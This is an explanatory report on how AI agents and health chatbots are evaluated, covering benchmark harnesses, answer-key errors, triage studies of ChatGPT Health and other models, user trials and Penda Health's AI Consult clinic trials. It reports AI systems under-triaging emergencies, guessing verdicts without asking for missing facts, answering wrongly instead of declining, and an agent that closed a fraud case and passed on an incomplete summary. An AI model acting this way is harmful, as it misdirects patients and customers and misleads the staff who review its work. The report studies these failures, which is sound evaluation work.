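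ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, now reports scores from both kinds of setup. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies' models, while an adapted harness shows what a model can do with its own provider's memory features. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's November figures for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Terminal-Bench, which tests models on command-line tasks, lists each model with the harness that ran it.

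| Benchmark | Model | Shared harness | Provider's own or adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPT-5.5 | 78.2% | 83.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Claude Fable 5 | 80.4% | 83.1% |

On Terminal-Bench, Fable 5 leads when the models run in a shared harness, and GPT-5.5 leads when each model runs in its own company's harness. But both gaps are close to or within the margin of error.

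Reporting scores without naming the harness can make progress look faster than it was. The table in ARC Prize's *Results* lists one ARC-AGI-3 score per release, 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September. The July score comes from the standard harness, while the September score matches the one from the adapted harness. With the standard harness both times, the score still rose from 7.8% to 62.7%.

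A company that buys a model will usually put it in a harness that no leaderboard has tested, and an AI agent may write that harness. *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents a business's records, a client with requirements, some existing code and a limit on running costs. Each had to build a working customer-service agent, which then faced simulated customers. The best coding setup, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, produced agents that passed 23.9% of the conversations, compared with 82.2% for agents built by experts. Newer models may have narrowed this gap, but it shows how much a system's performance can depend on how it is assembled.

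### Errors in the marking

A benchmark can score a task wrongly without anyone noticing. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can break the shop's policy by returning an item without asking the customer to confirm, and still pass because the database ends in the right state.

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) uses its title term for any case where a system is failing but its measurements look normal. It distinguishes failures that an extra check could reveal from those that no available signal could reveal. A check of the trace would easily reveal the missing confirmation, because the trace contains the whole conversation. The support desk customer's cancelled card is much harder to detect, because she never mentioned it and the company's records may not show it.

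Answer keys can also be wrong. τ³-Bench corrected some of the older airline, retail and telecom tasks, and many of the corrections came from outside audits, notably one by Amazon. Some tasks listed the wrong expected actions, and others were ambiguous. The airline set has only 50 tasks, so one wrong key can change a score by two points. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* leaves out some of those tasks and reports consistency, predictability, robustness and safety alongside accuracy.

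A wrong answer key can make an agent fail a task on every attempt, so the agent looks consistently bad at it. Yao and colleagues looked for ambiguous instructions by running each retail task more than 40 times and inspecting the tasks that agents rarely or never passed. This is a sensible way to find keys that reject good work, but it is much less likely to find keys that accept bad work, because agents pass those tasks often and so give nobody a reason to inspect them.

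Other benchmarks have also needed repairs. Artificial Analysis lists Terminal-Bench 4.1 as having the same 66 tasks as version 4.0, with updated checking programs. Version 1.1 of its legal benchmark, Harvey LAB-AA, checks work against the source documents and gives no credit to a submission that contains a material fabrication, even if it meets every criterion. These revisions don't show how common marking errors are, but a small difference between two models' scores could easily come from the marking.

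### Outside the test

The customer in a τ-bench task has all the facts that the task requires. Yao and colleagues rewrote the instructions until each allowed only one correct outcome, so that a program could mark the result. This makes the marking reliable but excludes customers who forget to mention something, such as a cancelled card. The banking tasks partly address this. In one, a customer reveals that a lost debit card has turned up in a jacket pocket, but only after the agent has frozen all three cards. But someone has to think of each surprise in advance, and real people may behave differently from the model that plays them. In medicine, results with simulated patients did not predict how real users would fare.

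The test also scores each conversation separately, so it has no queue of cases waiting for review. An agent that correctly passes a fraud report to the reviewer would succeed whether the reviewer is free or has a long backlog.

τ-bench also leaves out other companies' software. Its tools are fixed functions that always respond the same way to the same action on the same data. Each of the two booksellers' pricing programs would have passed a test like this every day, because the test would not have included the other program.

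Rare urgent cases may not appear in a benchmark. If one message in 100 is urgent, a random sample of 50 will contain no urgent messages about 60% of the time. Designers can add urgent cases, as medical triage benchmarks do, but an average over all tasks still gives them no extra weight.

Finally, the test ends when the customer leaves. If the agent sends the refund to the cancelled card, the database will match the target, and the problem will appear only days later, when the customer writes again to ask where her money is. A longer test could simulate the bank and the second message, but only if its designers had thought of cancelled cards.

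## Tests of whether AI systems escalate urgent cases

Some of the most detailed tests of escalation come from medicine, where they measure triage, the decision about how soon a patient needs care.

Escalation involves three decisions:

- recognising that a case may need a person;
- choosing whether to ask for more information, answer, or pass the case on;
- working out how to get the case to someone who will act on it.

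A system can miss the signs that a case is urgent, respond to them wrongly, or escalate the case without the information a reviewer needs to act. The support desk's agent made one of the first two mistakes when it refunded the charge and closed the fraud case. It made the third when it passed the case on with a summary that left out the unknown purchase.

A consumer health chatbot usually has no reviewer to send cases to, so it escalates by telling the patient to get help, and the patient then has to seek it. Most tests score only the chatbot's advice. They measure whether it recognizes an urgent case and chooses to escalate it, but not whether the case reaches someone who acts on it.

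### The test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on January 7, 2026. Two days later, researchers led from Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, started testing it (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*). They wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests and vital signs. They ran each of the 60 versions under 16 conditions, which produced 960 responses. The conditions varied the patient's race and sex, whether friends or family played down the symptoms, and whether something such as a lack of insurance made care hard to get.

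Three physicians set the correct level of urgency for each vignette. For half of the vignettes they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The other half had a single right answer:

| Right answer | Vignettes | Responses | Correct | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% | 64.8% | – |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
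| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% | 21.9% | 1.2% |
| Go to the emergency department | 4 | 64 | 48.4% | – | 51.6% |

ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 33 of its 64 responses to emergency cases (52%), each time recommending a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours. It also recommended more urgent care than the mildest cases needed, but never sent those patients to the emergency department.

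The chatbot's explanations show that it sometimes recognised a danger and then made the wrong choice. In an asthma case, it noted that the patient's carbon dioxide level was slightly high, an early sign of failing breathing. It then recommended the slower option, citing the patient's ability to speak in full sentences. The chatbot would have scored full marks on a test of whether it knew what a high carbon dioxide level means.

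ChatGPT Health can also show a banner with a link to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. The banner is the study's closest test of whether a case reaches a person, because it gives the user a direct route to one. Ramaswamy and colleagues ran 14 vignettes about patients with suicidal thoughts 16 times each, and the banner appeared for only four vignettes. For one patient, it appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when the message also contained normal test results.

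The senior author, Girish Nadkarni, describes the alerts as "inverted relative to clinical risk" in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). The counts in Ramaswamy and colleagues' supplement support this only weakly. The banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses (17%) when the patient had a method in mind, and in 25 of 128 (20%) when the patient did not. These figures suggest that the banner had little connection with risk, which is still a serious fault in a safeguard because a user in crisis could not rely on it.

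OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's design did not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold and gave a misleading picture of real-world performance. According to Medical Economics, the company said it had built the product for conversations in which patients can answer follow-up questions and add context.

Unlike ordinary use, the study's prompt told ChatGPT Health to rely only on the information in the message and to pick one letter from A to D, even if it would normally ask clarifying questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues accept that a single letter leaves out the hedged advice a chatbot might give in open conversation. But they argue that real patients provide less complete information than the vignettes did, so performance with real patients is unlikely to be better. This inference would be safe if the chatbot never asked questions.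 If it does ask, its performance depends on how much of the missing information it recovers, which the study did not measure.

### What the 52% depends on

The 64 emergency responses came from only four vignettes: two versions of a worsening asthma case and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood of people with diabetes. The asthma vignettes accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. In the study's peer review file, one reviewer pointed out that the 16 experimental conditions had little effect on the chatbot's advice, so the 960 tests were not really separate.

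The rate also depends on which emergencies the testers include. During peer review, Ramaswamy and colleagues added stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta, and ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Including these responses lowers the share of emergencies it missed from 52% to 17% (33 of 192). Neither figure estimates how often it misses emergencies in general, because the testers did not choose cases to match the mix that real users bring. Nadkarni says in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that the chatbot had trouble with cases that have an "element of time", where it must judge how long the patient can wait. This explanation fits both asthma and ketoacidosis, but two conditions are not enough to establish it.

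Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, investigated how much of the result came from the format of the test. They began with five general-purpose models and 17 scenarios of their own. For an asthma case, they ran each model 25 times with a forced choice of letter and 25 times with a free-text answer. The clinical content was the same in both formats:

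| Model | Chose emergency care, forced letter | Recommended emergency care, free text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% |

These results seem to support OpenAI's objection, since three models failed only when they had to pick a letter. Fraile Navarro and colleagues initially concluded that more natural conversation improved the models' performance. They withdrew that general claim after a second experiment, which used the 60 vignettes from the original study.

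The second experiment tested six models on messages in either the original wording or a version rewritten in a patient's style. The models had to answer with either a letter or free text. A physician checked that the rewritten messages kept the same facts and urgency. Two LLM judges converted the free-text answers into letters.

| Wording | Answer | Accuracy, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
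|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter (the exact original prompt) | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

This time, free text made the models look less safe. Switching to it changed overall accuracy by less than six points but tripled the share of emergencies that the models under-triaged. A reader who saw only the accuracy scores would conclude that the format hardly mattered.

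Much of the increase in under-triage seems to come from converting the models' prose advice into lettered triage categories. When the patient described symptoms of ketoacidosis but gave no test results, the models typically said to check blood glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not test. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had told the judges to score the main recommendation and ignore the contingencies, so the judges often recorded this advice as "see a doctor within 24–48 hours". When the models had to choose a letter themselves in response to the same message, they chose the emergency department in all 12 runs.

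Some of the change may also come from differences in the advice itself. The models produced a new answer in each format, so the experiment cannot separate these differences from differences in scoring. One case remained difficult in every format. When the patient with asthma gave only symptoms and history, the models chose emergency care in four of 12 runs with the exact original prompt, two of 12 with patient-style wording and a letter answer, and none of 12 with patient-style free text.

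Even the right answer to the asthma case is open to dispute, because the physician who audited the free-text answers did not agree that the case required the emergency department. The physician reviewed 15 answers in detail, most of them contested, and chose a level of urgency within the original study's accepted range for only six. If the original study had accepted seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours for asthma, ChatGPT Health's misses would have fallen from 33 to five.

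Fraile Navarro and colleagues' results show that the 52% figure is not a stable property of such models. They do not show that ChatGPT Health was safe, because the researchers did not test it, as it was not available in their region. Adding or subtracting a fixed amount would not correct for the answer format, because forcing models to answer with a letter caused failures in the first experiment and removed them in the second.

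### Advice that depends on the next message

Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that 60% of the models' free-text answers made escalation depend on facts the patient still had to check or report, such as a glucose reading, and 37% included at least one direct question to the patient. Both figures are approximate because they come from keyword searches.

A test that sends a single message cannot properly score advice that depends on what happens next. Suppose a chatbot tells a woman with diabetes to check her glucose and go to the emergency department if it is above 250. The escalation succeeds if she has a meter, gets a reading of 300 and goes, but fails if she has no meter, or sees the 300 and decides to wait until morning. The chatbot's message is the same in each case, and a judge has to label it without knowing which outcome would follow.

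Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend testing models in conversations with scripted patients. Testers would write the patient's answers in advance, so every model that asked for the glucose reading would get the same one. This would measure whether a model asks useful questions and changes its advice based on the answers. Researchers would still need to study real people to find out whether patients follow the advice.

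The models have also changed since January. According to the study's log, ChatGPT Health was then running on a version of GPT-5 mini. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May, is better at recognising urgent needs and asking for context. Physicians who compared responses found that it missed warning signs or referrals less often than older models, and less often than physicians who had unlimited time to write their own answers. OpenAI began a general US release of the health product in July, according to its *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026).

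Newer models also had under-triage rates below 52% in an independent test on respiratory questions, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in four of 50 high-risk responses (8%), Gemini 3.5 Flash in eight and Grok 4.1 in eleven. The test used different cases, so the gap between 8% and 52% does not measure how much OpenAI's models have improved.

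### Asking before advising

Some benchmarks count asking for more information as a correct answer. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) contains 500 cases reconstructed from medical conversations and consultations. Each case has up to three stages, and the patient reveals more at each one. At every stage, the right action is to ask for more information, advise self-care or monitoring, recommend non-urgent care, or recommend urgent care.

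Hua and colleagues tested 11 models on 269 stages, giving them either the patient's words alone or those words plus a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. When the right step was to ask for more information, the models did so in 19.0% of responses without the instruction and 33.5% with it. Their most common mistake was to recommend a non-urgent appointment, which can end the conversation before the patient mentions the symptom that would have made the case urgent.

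Tests that use only complete case descriptions would miss many of these errors. On the public half of the test set, models given the instruction averaged 73.9% accuracy at the final stage of each case, when the patient had revealed everything, but 58.4% across all stages. They handled only 34.9% of cases correctly from beginning to end.

The models also differed in the kind of mistake they made. With the instruction, GPT-5.5 failed to recommend urgent care in 9.8% of urgent cases, but it recommended professional care in 56.9% of the cases that didn't yet call for it. Gemini Pro recommended unneeded professional care in 14.6% of such cases but missed 37.3% of urgent ones. As with the support desk's alerts, which model is better depends partly on how many cases staff can handle.

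CARE-Bench also gives each response a single label, even when the response mixes several kinds of answer. When a user wrote only that she felt dizzy and asked what to do, ChatGPT-5.5 replied with self-care advice, a long list of reasons to call an ambulance and, at the end, some questions. GPT-5.5 assigned the labels. In a sample of 120 responses, one human reviewer agreed with 95% of its labels and another with 85%. A limit of about 225 words per response may also have cut off some questions at the end. Hua and colleagues flagged 14.3% of the responses without the instruction as possibly affected, so the true share of responses that asked for information could be somewhat higher than 19.0%.

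The patient's next message in CARE-Bench is also the same whatever the model says, so the benchmark shows whether a model tries to get more information, but not whether its questions would have led the patient to mention the missing fact.

*PSEBench* (Han, Young and colleagues, 2026) tests decisions about hospital reporting rather than patient care, and lets models ask questions and receive answers. When something goes wrong in a Minnesota hospital, staff must decide whether it is one of 29 kinds of event that state policy requires them to report. Han and colleagues generated 5,074 such cases. In 1,362 of them, the description omitted a fact needed for the decision, which the model could request from a simulated records system. In another 257, the policy itself was unclear, and the right verdict was "uncertain", which means a person should review the case.

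GPT-5 gave the right verdict in 90.2% of all cases but in only 7.8% of the unclear ones, and it called 72.4% of the unclear ones reportable. Its overall accuracy was still high because unclear cases make up only 5% of the benchmark. A model that got all the clear cases right but never sent anything to a person would score 94.9%, slightly above GPT-5.5's 94.6%.

Accuracy can also hide a failure to ask for missing facts. Han and colleagues designed the incomplete cases so that the remaining facts fitted either verdict. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B reached the right verdict in 67.9% of these cases, although it asked no questions in 77.1% of them. Even if it was right every time it asked, it must have guessed correctly without asking in at least 45% of the cases. A hospital that relied on the model would have no way to tell these guesses from verdicts based on the facts.

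Stronger models did better on both measures. GPT-5.5 marked 66.5% of the unclear cases as uncertain, and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to ask a question in only 9.4% of the incomplete ones. But Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, asked questions in 86% of the incomplete cases and scored only 24.6 out of 100 for identifying the missing facts, so a model that asks often may not be asking about the right things.

### Admitting ignorance

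To decide when to ask for help, a system needs some ability to detect which questions it can't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of difficult factual questions that a model may decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined.

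In autumn 2026, the firm reported a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Suppose two models each have an accuracy of 60% on 100 questions, but one has a rate of 4% and the other 59%. Of the 40 questions that each fails to answer correctly, the first will answer one or two wrongly and decline the rest, while the second will answer about 24 wrongly.

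Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate model, at 68%, but Gemini 4 Carbon scores higher on the benchmark's main index, which penalizes wrong answers (54 against 46). When it introduced the benchmark, Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that tests without this penalty encourage developers to build models that attempt every question.

Developers can reduce guessing without making a model less accurate. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and was no less accurate. But a low hallucination rate is not enough to make a model useful, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

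Declining to answer is also different from escalating. If the support desk's agent tells a customer it cannot say whether a charge is fraudulent and then ends the chat, it has avoided a wrong answer, but the reviewer still doesn't know about the case.

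## Trials with patients, clinicians and the public

Good advice from a chatbot helps only if the patient describes the right symptoms, understands the reply and acts on it. To find out how often that happens, researchers have to give the system to people and record what they decide and, ideally, how they fare afterwards. Large trials have done this with members of the public, clinicians and women attending breast screening.

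### Chatbots in the hands of the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the UK for *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Each participant read about a patient with everyday symptoms, imagined being that patient, and said which health service they needed and which medical conditions made them think so. The options were self-care, a routine appointment, an urgent appointment, the emergency department, or an ambulance.

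Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right service for each. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions. A participant's answer counted as correct if it named at least one condition on the list.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each consulted a chatbot running one model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they normally used at home, which for most people meant a search engine or the National Health Service website. Participants completed up to two scenarios, and each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

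| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| A relevant condition comes up in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User names a relevant condition at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right service | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User chooses the right service | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

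People with a chatbot were worse at naming a relevant condition than the control group, who had none. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, though fewer than half of them did. All four groups chose the right service about equally often, 43% overall, and all four tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

A patient's safety depends more on the choice of service than on the measure that fell from an average of 94.9% to under 34.5%. The models working alone chose the right service in only 56.3% of cases on average, so they would have misdirected more than two patients in five even if every user had given them all the facts and followed their advice exactly. For Llama 3, the difference in choice of service between the model alone and its users was not statistically significant.

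### Where the right answer was lost

Some of the loss occurred because the models never received the facts they needed. When given the whole scenario, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time, but a relevant condition came up in only about 69% of conversations with users. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts, one for each pairing of model and scenario. In 16, the user's first message gave only part of the information. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked, and the other nine never did.

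The models' advice also changed with small differences in wording. Newsmax's *Study* (2026), a Reuters report, describes two users who sent very similar messages about the same subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. One mentioned a stiff neck, sensitivity to light and the worst headache ever, and the chatbot correctly said to go to hospital. The other called the headache "terrible", and the chatbot suggested lying down in a dark room. Neither user could have known that the choice of adjective might matter.

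A larger loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. Models mentioned at least one in about 69% of conversations, but fewer than 34.5% of users' final answers included one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of them were correct. Of the conditions that users then listed, 38.7% were correct, so users were hardly better at picking the right suggestions than chance.

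Part of this second drop may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if any listed condition matched, and wrong guesses were not penalized, so longer lists had an advantage. Users listed only 1.33 conditions on average. But someone deciding whether to call an ambulance or go to bed also has to settle on a likely condition, and the chatbots gave users little help in choosing one.

Users contributed to the problems in different ways. Several asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and so got narrow answers. When asked to explain their choice, one user said the AI had seemed pretty confident. Another deliberately withheld a symptom and later used it to test the chatbot's suggestions. The models also made clear errors. In one conversation, a chatbot recommended calling both a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency number. Users sometimes noticed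 such mistakes and redirected the conversation.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

Developers could have discovered these problems before release if a cheaper test had predicted them. Bean and colleagues tried two.

The researchers took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for a human candidate. But their scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did using the models. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right. An exam question states every relevant fact and ends when the candidate answers, so it doesn't test either point at which information was lost.

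The other test kept the conversation but replaced the human participants with GPT-4o, which was instructed to use lay language and invent no symptoms. It talked to each chatbot ten times per scenario. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right service in 57.3%, well above the real participants' rates. They were also evidently far too uniform to stand in for ten different people. In 26 of the 30 pairings of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right service or all ten chose the wrong one.

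The simulations might still have been useful if they had shown which scenarios people would find hard. A regression slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients scored ten points higher on a scenario, people also scored ten points higher. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for the choice of service, and about zero or slightly negative for naming conditions. With only ten scenarios per model, the margins of error are wide (±0.25 to ±0.51), so a moderate relationship is possible. Even so, the results are a reason for caution about benchmarks such as τ-bench, which also simulate users. A better simulator might predict people's results more accurately, but someone would have to check it against real users first.

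### Imagined symptoms and older models

The participants were not ill. Unlike real patients, they had a written list of symptoms, but they also had no pain, no fear and little reason to keep asking. In CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, Ethan Goh of Stanford University points out that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health. It is hard to say which way these differences bias the results. The scenarios also covered common conditions, for which a web search works fairly well, and a chatbot might be more useful to someone with a rare one.

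The models in the trial date from 2024. OpenAI told CNA that the version tested had been withdrawn and that its current models are much better at health questions. In Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, a co-author of the trial replies that triage studies of newer models suggest the same problems remain. But those studies tested the models on vignettes, without real users, so they only weakly support this claim.

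In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) tested whether recent models ask for missing facts. They wrote four cases that open with a vague message and ran them on three models in July 2026. In one case, a patient who has been throwing up suspects food poisoning, and only later mentions having diabetes and skipping an insulin dose. In nine of the 12 runs, the model gave self-care advice in its first reply, before the patient had answered any questions. In the vomiting case, none of the three models began by asking about long-term illness or regular medicines.

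A short instruction to ask questions first cut the nine to zero. But only one of the three models then asked the vomiting patient about illness or medicines, so the instruction changed the order of the conversation more reliably than it uncovered the decisive fact. The patients in these runs were scripts or another language model, and the trial's results show that simulated patients can be poor substitutes for people. The experiment suggests that models released since 2024 still give advice before they know enough, which was one cause of the trial's failures. It does not show whether people now make better decisions with a chatbot than without one. According to Newsmax, the Oxford team plans further trials in other countries and languages, repeated over time.

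### An adviser that clinicians had to ask

Clinicians can also fail to benefit from a model's advice, even though they know which symptoms matter and can judge a suggested diagnosis. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI assistance than without it, and worse than the AI did alone.

Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, has provided much more evidence. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with a three-year qualification who diagnoses and prescribes independently. In February 2024, Penda added a tool called AI Consult to its electronic records. A clinician could press a button to send the current visit's notes, without the patient's name, to a language model for feedback.

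*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes Penda's audit of 100 cases. Reviewers gave 85 of the model's outputs one of the top two ratings and 14 a neutral rating, and could not assess one because the notes had too little detail. The reviewers found no unsafe advice. Yet clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits, and often ignored feedback that was correct and easy to act on.

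Use took time to reach even 60%. In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found from system logs that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over the first eight months. In interviews, clinicians said they used the tool for complicated cases and often skipped it when a case looked familiar. Such selective use is a poor way to catch mistakes, because a clinician who is confidently wrong sees no reason to consult the tool.

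*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a larger review, was less reassuring about the advice itself. Physicians examined 1,469 records from mid-2024. The model's advice agreed entirely or mostly with local guidelines in 99% of them, but in 7.8% it included at least one recommendation that the reviewers considered potentially harmful. A long reply can follow the guidelines in most respects and still suggest one wrong drug. If the rate in Penda's audit was also 7.8%, the chance of finding no harmful advice in a sample of 99 would be about 1 in 3,000. The two sets of reviewers therefore probably applied different standards or saw different kinds of output.

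Clinicians acted on the tool's feedback in only 38% of the reviewed visits, but 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations (58%) ended up wholly or partly in the final notes. Follow-up found no patients who had come to harm as a result. Still, the clinicians in charge did not filter the advice in the way that people writing a safety case would assume.

### When to interrupt a clinician

Penda rebuilt the tool so that clinicians didn't have to ask for its help. From January 2025, AI Consult ran in the background of every visit, using GPT-4o, and marked each part of the notes with a colour. Green meant no concerns. Yellow put a bell on the screen that the clinician could open or ignore. Red opened a pop-up that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing, but the clinician didn't have to follow its advice.

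The designers then had to choose when to run the check. Korom and colleagues explain that Penda first considered running it when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan, and taking it back in front of the patient was awkward. If the check ran too early, the model would flag problems in notes that the clinician was still writing. Penda chose to run it when the clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis, and moves to another part of the screen.

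This trigger caused an unexpected loop in testing. If a red alert about an earlier step appeared while a clinician was halfway through the clinical notes, the software treated the click acknowledging the alert as a sign that the notes were finished, and sent the half-written text to the model. This could produce another red alert, which needed another click. The model might have correctly flagged the text as incomplete, but the fault lay in how one part's output set off the other, as with the booksellers' pricing programs. Engineers ended the loop by no longer counting an acknowledgement as a trigger.

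Penda also had to decide which cases deserved a red alert. Too many would cause alert fatigue in clinicians, as repeated approval requests do in reviewers. Penda set the threshold mainly by putting worked examples of red, yellow and green cases in the model's instructions. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, always triggered a red alert, because a clinician cannot sensibly choose tests without them. At first, gaps in the patient's history did too. Those alerts were reasonable, but resolving them would have meant completely changing how the clinics took notes, so Penda relaxed the rule.

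Other faults appeared only in live use. Penda's staff sat in on visits and found that when many clinicians were working at once, replies slowed until they came too late to help. After a redesign, the average reply took less than three seconds. Some clinicians also wrote up their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, when an alert could no longer change the prescription.

Penda tracked whether alerts had any effect by counting the visits in which the last check of any category was still red. It did the same for a comparison group of clinicians, whose notes the model checked without showing them the results. At first, the rate was 35–40% in both groups, so visible alerts had almost no effect. Penda then coached clinicians, appointed respected colleagues to promote the tool, and told each person how they ranked against their peers. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who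 could see the alerts and stayed at 40% among those who could not.

During the early weeks, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in which AI Consult produced several red alerts advising oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Nobody could determine whether the clinician had seen the alerts, because the software did not yet record acknowledgements and did not reliably display red alerts. A test of the model would have counted its advice as a success.

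### Better notes, similar outcomes

Penda's quality study covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics, with half of the clinicians chosen at random to see alerts from an AI tool. A panel of 108 physicians graded the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, Korom and colleagues found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

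Before the coaching began, the reductions were only 6% and 4%, and neither was statistically significant. The model was the same in both periods, so a better model doesn't explain the difference. Coaching may not explain all of it either, because Penda had also adjusted the model's instructions and improved its speed.

The study has weaknesses. OpenAI paid for it and took part in the analysis. When two physicians graded the same visit, they agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. Visits also took longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it, which is a serious problem in a crowded clinic. In a later trial, however, the median was 11 minutes in both groups.

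*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of patient outcomes that randomised 103 clinical officers and enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death. Researchers phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and physicians who did not know the patient's group judged each reported event.

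| Measure | Study | Without alerts | With alerts | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic error in the notes | Quality study | about 35% | about 29% | Yes |
| Treatment error in the notes | Quality study | about 57% | about 49% | Yes |
| Not feeling better at the follow-up call | Quality study | 4.3% | 3.8% | No |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | Trial | 2.0% | 2.2% | No |
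| Death or hospital admission | Trial | 0.4% | 0.3% | No |

(The error rates in the table follow from the reductions that Korom and colleagues report and the number of visits needed to prevent one error.)

The trial confirmed that AI Consult improved the notes. In 2,000 graded visits, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher with the tool for each of diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness. But treatment failure occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool and 94 of 4,654 without it.

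These counts make the tool look very slightly harmful, but the trial's main analysis leans towards a benefit. The two groups of patients were spread unevenly across the clinics, with one clinic supplying 23% of the AI group and 9% of the comparison group. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool lowered the odds of treatment failure by 23%, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a "23% decrease" in treatment failures, but that figure is the adjusted estimate, and the raw numbers did not fall.

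### Why outcomes might not have changed

The simplest explanation is that treatment failures were too rare for a trial of this size. The researchers had planned to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, which would be a remarkable effect for an on-screen alert. Their results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's senior researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. The trial therefore makes a large benefit unlikely but provides little evidence about a small one.

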